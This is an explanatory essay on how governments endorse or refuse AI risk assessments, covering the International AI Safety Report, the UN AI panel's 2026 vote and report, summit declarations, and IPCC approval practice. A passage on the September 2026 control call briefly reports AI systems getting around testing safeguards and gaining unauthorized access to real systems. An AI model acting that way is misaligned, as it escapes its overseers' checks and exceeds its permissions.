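# Why states endorse or refuse scientific assessments of AI risk

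## What a scientific assessment is and how a state endorses one

A scientific assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts review existing research and state what is known, how certain it is, and what is disputed. Environmental policy has relied on such reports since at least the 1980s. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments review the summary of each report sentence by sentence before publication. Artificial intelligence now has two assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* is a yearly review of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The UK commissioned it after hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The other comes from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the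 General Assembly set up in August 2025 and that published a preliminary report in July 2026.

Experts write scientific assessments of AI risk, and governments can endorse them or refuse to. Endorsement is any formal act by which a government attaches its name to an assessment, from naming an expert to approving the text. Refusal is declining to do so when asked. The refusals that draw the most attention are American. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members and was not among the countries listed as backing that month's safety report. How much either refusal means depends on what the procedure had asked governments to do.

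### Assessments, declarations and treaties

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and to make it public in a form useful for decisions. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can easily tell who took part, what the product is and who issued it. Because the result must be public, private advice to a minister doesn't count. Their definition allows experts to do new research or only to weigh existing research, and both AI assessments only weigh existing research.

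Governments write summit declarations themselves, and these state intentions, whereas a scientific assessment reports findings. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The declaration takes note of several "voluntary and non-binding" frameworks, but it makes no claim about how likely or severe any AI risk is and does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*. Because declarations are not binding, organizations other than governments can sign them too. The company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po, for example, joined governments in signing the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

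Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, breaches it by developing or stockpiling biological weapons. An assessment contains no promises, so a government cannot breach it. An assessment may still inform a treaty, as the IPCC's reports inform the UN climate convention. A state can therefore back one kind of document while refusing another, as the United States did when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration one week after voting against the UN panel's members.

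### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Clark and his co-authors concluded from their cases that an assessment must meet three conditions to change policy. Its science must be right, and the people who use it must find it relevant and fairly made. They had begun the project expecting good science to explain why some assessments change policy and others have no effect. These three conditions recur throughout the literature on the subject.

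*Credibility* is the belief that the science is sound. Policymakers cannot check technical claims themselves, so they look for outward signs, such as peer review or the independence of the authors. For example, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* complains that the UN panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The article adds that none of this is evidence of capture. A sceptical reader may still discount the findings without checking the references.

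*Salience* is relevance to a decision the user has to make. A farmer in Zimbabwe choosing what to sow can use a forecast of this season's rain but has little use for a projection of global temperature in 2100. One of the book's case studies is about such farmers, some of whom used El Niño forecasts when planting.

*Legitimacy* is the belief that the process was fair and took account of the concerns of those it affects. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China's representative asked that the panel's working methods reflect countries at different stages of development, and Iran's asked that developing countries be heard. Both were concerned with who would have a say, as the panel had not yet produced any findings to dispute.

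Clark and colleagues treat these qualities as judgements that users make, so the same report can look credible in London and partisan in Delhi. They also make two claims that matter for designing an endorsement procedure: an assessment seems to need a minimum of all three qualities to have influence, though even that does not guarantee it, and a step that raises one often lowers another. Cash and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which found that efforts to bring science into policy work better when they strengthen all three at once.

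Endorsement procedures mainly serve to give an assessment legitimacy. A government that has named an expert or argued over a sentence finds it harder to dismiss the result as somebody else's work. But the procedures can also reduce the assessment's credibility if outsiders come to suspect that officials softened the text. The book draws these propositions from case studies and offers them for later testing, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting which report will succeed.

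### The acts of endorsement

Governments have at least six ways of putting their names to an assessment. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Act | What it commits the state to | What refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating an expert | One person's time and comments | No name beside the country |
| Taking note of a report | Acknowledging that the report exists | Getting the sentence struck out, or staying out of the joint text |
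| Welcoming a report | A favourable view of the work as a whole | Insisting on "notes" in place of "welcomes" |
| Accepting a whole report | The judgement that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced | An objection in the meeting that accepts it |
| Approving a summary line by line | Every sentence of the summary | Holding out against a sentence until the wording changes |
| Voting to create or staff the body | The body's mandate or its membership | A vote against, or an abstention |

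The bottom row fits the ranking least well. A recorded vote is the most formal and public of these acts, though the General Assembly can also set up a body by consensus, without a vote. But states make this decision before the panel has written anything, so it doesn't show whether they accept the findings, and a state that votes for a panel may later disagree with everything it writes.

A government can easily nominate a panel member or withhold a nomination. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 shows Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", and both are among the nominating countries in the report's February 2026 edition. An empty place may therefore only reflect delay, but a government can also refuse quietly by never filling it. According to the same list, panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries.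 This is the closest the procedure comes to an obligation, and it applies to the expert rather than the government. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to his country's AI specialists.

In UN usage, "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms that "constitute neither approval nor disapproval", according to the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), adopted as decision 55/488 in September 2001. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, used similar wording in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), where they "note the publication" of the interim version of the safety report. The Assembly's definition does not govern a summit text, and the ministers were slightly warmer than neutral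 because they also said they looked forward to the final version, but they did not vouch for any of the report's contents.

Welcoming goes further because it expresses a view. Some statements also promise to use the work. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, issued at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the signatories say they intend to use assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report* to guide their policies. The words "where appropriate" leave each of them free to decide when.

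Acceptance and line-by-line approval have exact meanings at the IPCC, which sets out its rules in a fact sheet. Governments accept the long underlying report as a whole, without debating its sentences. They approve the summary for policymakers, the short version written for them, by discussing each line in detail with the scientific authors present, and only this procedure ties a government to particular sentences. The IPCC also uses an intermediate procedure, "adoption", in which governments discuss a report section by section, for reports that draw its other reports together.

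General Assembly votes need careful interpretation. The Assembly often decides without a vote, in which case no state's position is recorded and silence counts as consent. Resolution 79/325, which created the UN panel, passed that way. The appointment of the members in February 2026 went to a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate objected to the member Russia had nominated. Ukraine did not object to the panel itself and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. The Assembly voted on all 40 names as a single list, so a government could not vote against just one of them.

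### How the International AI Safety Report handles governments

The rules date from February 2024, when Bengio's team was preparing the first edition. The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the rules, but they leave out the IPCC's most distinctive step, approval by governments.

Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say over content, including the wording. Governments have input only through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which the United Nations and each country present at Bletchley Park nominate a representative. The panel meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts, but neither governments nor their nominees vote on the text at any stage. The Chair and the secretariat, a support staff that the UK provides, try to bring the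 panel to a consensus, and the Chair decides if they fail. Members see a near-final version before publication, and anyone who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The UK wrote these procedures for the first report and expected to revise them for later ones, but their main features remain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the advisory panel for the 2026 edition gave "technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content. The edition also carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the previous edition, had a blunter disclaimer without the word "necessarily". It also printed each nominee's name next to the country. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations and sends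 readers to a website for the names, which makes a government's support, if anything, less visible.

The safety report has no signature page. A state "signs" it by appearing in the list of those that nominated an adviser, and "declines to sign" by being absent from that list. Governments speak in their own voice only in the foreword. So far, only ministers from the countries hosting the summits have written one, with British and French ministers doing so for 2025 and British and Indian ministers for 2026. A minister can praise the project in a foreword without taking responsibility for any particular finding.

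China's nominee in both 2025 lists was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the American nominees were Commerce Department officials. The rules treat academics and working civil servants alike, though a reader might reasonably take a civil servant's nomination as evidence of wider support within the government.

### How the UN panel handles governments

The UN panel's charter is General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025. It gives governments more say in choosing the experts than in what they write.

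Selection starts with an open call, which ran from late September to the end of October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General then draws up a list of 40 people. Under the resolution, he must look for outstanding expertise and a balance of regions and of women and men, and give "due consideration" to people whom member states have nominated. He may choose no more than two people of the same nationality or with the same employer, and nobody who works for the UN system. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The General Assembly appoints the people on the list for three years.

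Once appointed, members serve "in their personal capacity", so they take no instructions from a government and their membership does not commit any government. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel although their government voted against appointing it. The panel picks its own two co-chairs, and one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. In March 2026 it chose Bengio, who also leads the other AI assessment, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

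The resolution confines the panel to the non-military uses of AI. The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may describe what is known about a problem that governments face but may not tell them which policy to adopt. The panel can also write thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear members' views. Governments can criticise the work on those occasions, but neither they nor the UN secretariat can amend it, because the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted to keep UN agencies, which compete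 with each other for mandates and money, out of the substance.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different design, in which an advisory council could change the report's language and would approve the final version, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The resolution does not include such a council.

It also contains very little on how 40 people should settle a disagreement. The UK's representative raised this on the day of the vote and urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The preliminary report of July 2026 offers a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. Tech Policy Press criticizes this most strongly, because the panel's mandate is to document disagreement among scientists as well as agreement,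 and a general disclaimer does not show readers who disagreed about what. On paper, the safety report handles this better because it provides footnotes for dissenters.

Governments keep control over whether the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI continues. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review planned for 2027. The panel is also due to present its next annual report that year, in New York in May. Governments partly control its funding too, as the resolution supports the panel from existing UN resources and encourages states and private donors to contribute voluntarily.

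### How much a refusal withholds

Neither AI assessment requires governments to accept its text, let alone approve it, so a state that endorses one commits itself to less. A government will struggle to dispute a sentence its delegates agreed to in an IPCC meeting, but it can name an adviser to the safety report, or vote for the UN panel's members, and still reject any finding in either report without contradicting itself.

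A refusal therefore has less effect on an AI assessment than on an IPCC report. In the IPCC, a government that will not agree can delay a sentence or force a change in it, whereas in the AI procedures the writers decide the wording with or without its agreement. When the United States dropped off the list for the 2026 safety report, the report lost one adviser's comments, one country's name, and any influence that name would have had on readers in Washington. The American vote against the UN panel prevented a unanimous start, but the panel's 40 members, including the two Americans, still took their seats.

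## Which states backed the AI assessments, 2023 to 2026

Thirty countries nominated advisers to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, listed advisers from all of them except the United States. Nine days later, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India have been listed in the safety report throughout, and none of them opposed the panel.

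| Date | Act | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agree to support a safety report | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, as host | Agreed | Agreed |
| May 2024 | Interim safety report | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser, wrote a foreword | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser |
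| January 2025 | First full safety report | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser, wrote a foreword | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser |
| August 2025 | General Assembly creates the UN panel without a vote | Let it pass | Spoke for it with the Group of 77 | Let it pass | Spoke for it | Spoke for it through the Group of 77 |
| 3 February 2026 | Second safety report | Absent from the list | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser, wrote a foreword | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser, wrote a foreword |
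| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members | Voted against | Not opposed | Not opposed | Welcomed it | Not opposed |

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes India, usually speaks together with China. The EU has no vote in the General Assembly, though its member states do. The UN's account of the February vote lists only the states that voted against or abstained, so "not opposed" can mean either a vote in favour or no vote.

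### The safety report up to January 2025

At the Bletchley Park summit, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and the EU all signed a political text, the Bletchley Declaration, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The countries at the summit also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The mandate for both editions of the safety report comes from that agreement. Governments could agree easily because the report had not yet been written and each of them could send an adviser.

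*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had each nominated an adviser. The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only one of these 32 advisers who asked for a disagreement to go on the record. He objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought the language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In a separate entry, he asked for later editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply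 of reliable information, and to cover regulatory approaches that might help. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Seoighe did not dispute any finding about what AI systems can do or how likely a harm is. His complaint about tone concerned how policymakers would receive the evidence, and his other requests concerned scope. Ireland nominated him again for the 2025 edition and is on the 2026 list, which shows that a government's adviser can criticize the report in print without the government leaving it. The silence of the other 31 advisers is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the interim report was rushed, as Bengio acknowledged, and its contributors stated that they still disagreed on several questions, some of them major.

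The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. It lists the same 30 countries, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joining the EU and the UN, and Khan is again the American adviser. The introductory page now includes a statement that AI helps people and organizations most of the time, in most applications. The equivalent page of the interim version had nothing as positive. The new statement partly addresses the Irish complaint, though the writers may have had other reasons for adding it. The contents page no longer lists a section for differing views.

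Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so the American nomination came from his administration. Biden left office in January 2025, the month the report was published, and the January 2025 list does not show what Donald Trump's administration thought of the report.

### The UN panel, created without a vote

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the UN AI panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The new US administration could have objected, but neither it nor any other delegation asked for a vote. At the same meeting, the United States did ask for a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The vote was 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action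 on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, urged everyone to support the resolution. He warned that the group had not given up its priorities despite its flexibility in the negotiations, chiefly helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and stressed that the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence.

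Within a month, at a Security Council debate the day before the Global Dialogue's launch, the United States publicly opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The resolution had already passed, so the United States' next chance to act on its opposition was when the panel's members were appointed.

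### February 2026

The second safety report came first. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries as nominating advisers, all of which were also on the 2025 list, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN. They describe the advisers as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct, since the total is 32, but leaving out "and international organisations" would overstate the number of countries.

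Bengio, the report's Chair, said when it came out that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. In practice, that meant giving up its place in the list of nominating countries. The Department of Commerce, Khan's employer, did not respond to a request for comment, so the public record contains no American explanation. If Bengio's account is right, the report mainly lost formal American endorsement, since its writers had American comments on at least some drafts.

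American institutions took part in the 2026 edition although their government did not. Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both the 2025 and 2026 editions, as did the research organization RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition but is not among the 2025 reviewers. China's government kept its adviser, but Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, is not among those for 2026. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, remained senior advisers. Whether a government took part is therefore weak evidence of whether its country's companies and scientists did.

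The second edition is also narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation and would help the report complement the UN panel.

The General Assembly appointed that panel on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative, who had asked for the recorded vote, stated a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic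 competition in this century.

Her argument fits the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, better than it fits the panel, which has no power to regulate and may not prescribe policy. It also contained no criticism of the 40 experts. The phrase "as currently constituted" might leave room for a panel built differently, but an objection to the UN's competence in the whole field leaves much less. The United States did not refuse all UN appointments. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, without a vote.

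Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate said Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. According to the delegate, he had close links with several Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised the risk of a conflict of interest. Ukraine's abstention was therefore not opposition to a scientific assessment of AI. The United Nations reports no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

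China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In UN usage, the term means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The UK's representative argued that people will not adopt AI systems widely unless they trust them, and that they would likewise use the panel's reports only if they trusted its independence and rigour. The UK made its support conditional on those qualities and asked for published working rules.

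Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all, and Mexico very much regretted that the request for one covered the whole list. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. Several of these are close American allies, but none followed the United States.

Of the Assembly's 193 members, 121 recorded a position and 72 did not. A missing vote may reflect disapproval, but it may equally reflect a small delegation with another meeting to attend, and the result does not show which. The vote is therefore firm evidence about the breadth of support and about the four states that did not support the list, but poor evidence about the states that did not record a position.

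### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio, as co-chair, was blunter in the accompanying press release, saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase, either on its own or through malicious users. China's state news agency, Xinhua, carried his statement at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), whereas the American government had voted against the panel.

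The panel also said that governments need evidence to regulate well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The safety report had described the same problem five months earlier and called it the "evidence dilemma". The overlap is unsurprising, since Bengio leads both bodies, but it means that a government looking for a more comfortable scientific message will not find one by choosing between them.

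The United States accounts for roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15 percent, according to the panel's figures as given in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The 117 supporting governments therefore do not include the United States, which has by far the most AI computing on its territory. The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

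The panel presented the report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the panel's work. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, which were not the themes of the panel's warning. Five months earlier her government had called the dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, so taking part was a concession, though a small one because it sent an adviser rather than a minister. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior official for digital policy, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

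China's February request for capacity-building matched what governments in general wanted most, though the panel's central warning was about safeguards. Six months of consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. At a meeting of officials and researchers that Tanner and colleagues convened later in July, some participants credited the panel with taking the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and noted that the panel has a three-year term, while the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

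### The declarations

Governments also signed or refused several political declarations over the same period. The same five parties were much less consistent on these than on the assessments.

| Date | Declaration | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed |
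| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at launch | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed | Signed by the Commission's president | Not signed |

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, the United States because it found the text too close to regulation and the United Kingdom because it found it too vague. Vice President JD Vance told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The Times reported that the United States had insisted beforehand on a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. Both details come from *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.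 The British government complained that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity" on global governance. Weeks before, both countries had been listed in the first full safety report, and the British government had paid for its secretariat.

According to the Times, the United States wanted three subjects kept out of the Paris text, including environmental impacts and existential risk. The second safety report left out environmental impacts, but the United States still took its name off. The report kept a chapter on loss of control over AI systems, which is probably close to what the Paris negotiators meant by existential risk.

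In New Delhi a year later, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States still endorsed the declaration due the next day, along with nearly 90 other countries, although Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, had taken his remark to mean that it would stay out. Kratsios had objected to bureaucracies and centralized control, and the declaration creates neither, since it mentions only voluntary and non-binding frameworks. Days earlier, the United States had voted against a panel that could not bind it either, so a lack of legal force alone does not predict US support.

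In 2026 the United States and China each backed a separate international document on AI, neither of which is a scientific assessment. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which takes a pro-growth approach. The summit was part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed the year before.

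*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) followed on 21 September. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at launch. Norway and Finland head the list, which also includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

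Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains the difference. She also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Five of those six are on the 2026 safety report's list, so most of the large absentees were willing to back an assessment of AI risk. The call they did not sign asked for mandatory tests and a possible new institution. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20, so indifference seems unlikely to explain his government's absence from the call.

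The groupings also overlap, since Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU all joined Pax Silica in June and are represented on the September call. Trump was arguing that week for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, judged that this set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. That is a columnist's view of what the two leaders said, but formally neither China nor the United States joined the call.

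The call stayed open to further signatures. On 9 November France, which had not signed at launch, issued the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduce its text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

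The Paris Call credits five earlier efforts with preparing the ground, including the September call and a Security Council meeting held two days after it. The five do not include the safety report or the UN panel. The September call does not mention either of them, although its signatories cite warnings from leading scientists.

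## The IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line

The IPCC's 195 member governments agree on what each report will cover before writing begins, comment on the drafts, and approve the summary. A government that dislikes a finding has several chances to change how the summary words it, so it seldom has to choose between endorsing the report and refusing to.

Three working groups write the main reports: one on climate science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (cutting emissions). A shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. A full cycle usually takes five to seven years.

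### From outline to acceptance

Governments first decide whether to commission a report and when it should appear. Officials and researchers then meet to draft an outline of chapter titles and bullet points, which governments approve. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck draws on IPCC sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022 and finds that disputes start at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines to turn attention away from the main causes of climate change.

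Governments, universities and other organisations with observer status then nominate authors. The authors write the chapters on their own. Three rounds of review follow, the first by experts, the second by experts and governments, and the third by governments alone. The comments show the authors which passages delegates will contest. De Pryck thinks this may lead authors to censor themselves, though some keep a contested passage and prepare to defend it.

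The summary for policymakers condenses more than a thousand pages into about thirty. Hughes, in *The Politics of Approval*, found that delegates often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session. The co-chairs who run the session time the release carefully, because an early release gives governments time to build stronger objections, while a late one can lead to complaints at the start of the week.

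The session lasts about five days. Staff project a passage onto a screen, its authors sit beside the chair, and delegates propose changes. If a few delegations stay unhappy, the chair sends them and the authors into a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a "contact group", a formal parallel meeting co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which sometimes runs over several days. The new wording then goes back to the full meeting, where the chair treats it as agreed once nobody asks to speak. Delegates accept the full report last.

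### Why a single government can block a sentence

The IPCC's rules, which date from shortly after its first assessment in 1990, tell governments to use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they fail, a government can have its differing view recorded. The session does not vote on sentences, so one persistent delegation can delay a passage. Because the meeting has to end with an approved text, the pressure to settle grows each day. De Pryck's flowchart of the process shows three possible outcomes: delegates agree on the passage, the summary or the minutes record the disagreement of a few, or the meeting deletes the passage because too many still object.

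Line-by-line approval gives governments a partial veto, because the summary must also match the chapters of the underlying report. When a delegate proposes a change, the authors say whether it fits those chapters. Governments could in principle override them, but De Pryck notes that doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

The matching rule is much better at keeping false sentences out of the summary than at keeping true ones in, because a summary that omits an awkward finding or states it vaguely is still consistent with a chapter that states it plainly. Governments that want a weaker text therefore have good reason to omit findings or word them vaguely.

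Delegations also hold back because they dislike being named as the only dissenter. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia kept objecting to text that a contact group had settled in its absence, but withdrew one objection when the alternative was a footnote recording that it alone disagreed. Authors can restrain delegations too, by threatening to resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, recalled that delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when the authors said they would resign. The two sides reached a deal the next day.

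### Objecting without refusing

The mildest way for governments to alter the summary is to change a qualifier. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia wanted to weaken the statement that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, either by dropping "very" or by writing "increasingly" in front of it. In 2022, during approval of the mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to insert "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions. The word generally refers to fossil fuel use without carbon capture, so each insertion narrowed the range of emissions the sentence covered.

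Governments also add text. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval session, making it the longest the IPCC has produced. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its messages harder to pass on. That is possible, but the text also grows because delegates often ask the authors to explain a term or include another finding. Hughes also says that most interventions only swap words or reorder sentences, and that some make the science clearer.

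Line-by-line approval does the most damage when it leads to deletion. The draft of the 2014 mitigation summary grouped countries by income and showed how much each group emitted. Developed countries favoured these groupings. Some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep the division in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which only developed countries had to meet emission targets. A contact group met over three days without agreeing, and the session dropped four figures and all the accompanying paragraphs. The opponents said openly that they objected because negotiators would use the summary in the talks on a new climate agreement, which became the Paris Agreement.

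The authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, which Hughes considers a largely symbolic victory. Anyone could read the analysis, but because governments had not approved it, no negotiator could hold another government to it.

### The 2023 Synthesis Report, passage by passage

Delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report. *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks from inside the room, names the governments that spoke in the full meeting. Delegates reopened the draft text, although IPCC authors had taken much of it word for word from reports in the same cycle whose summaries governments had already approved.

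An early sentence in the summary on greenhouse gases named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia asked to delete the names. New Zealand suggested writing that methane "followed" carbon dioxide, to show which gas had contributed more. The authors accepted this, and Togo and Niger said it would help countries with limited resources set priorities, but Saudi Arabia and China opposed it. A huddle then replaced the bracketed names with a footnote giving each gas's exact contribution. The footnote is more precise than the brackets were, but a minister who reads only the main text of that sentence no longer learns which gases matter most.

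India also wanted to delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide concentrations in 2019 were higher than at any time in at least two million years, because it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen governments objected, including Zambia, Sudan, Indonesia and the United States, and the sentence stayed unchanged.

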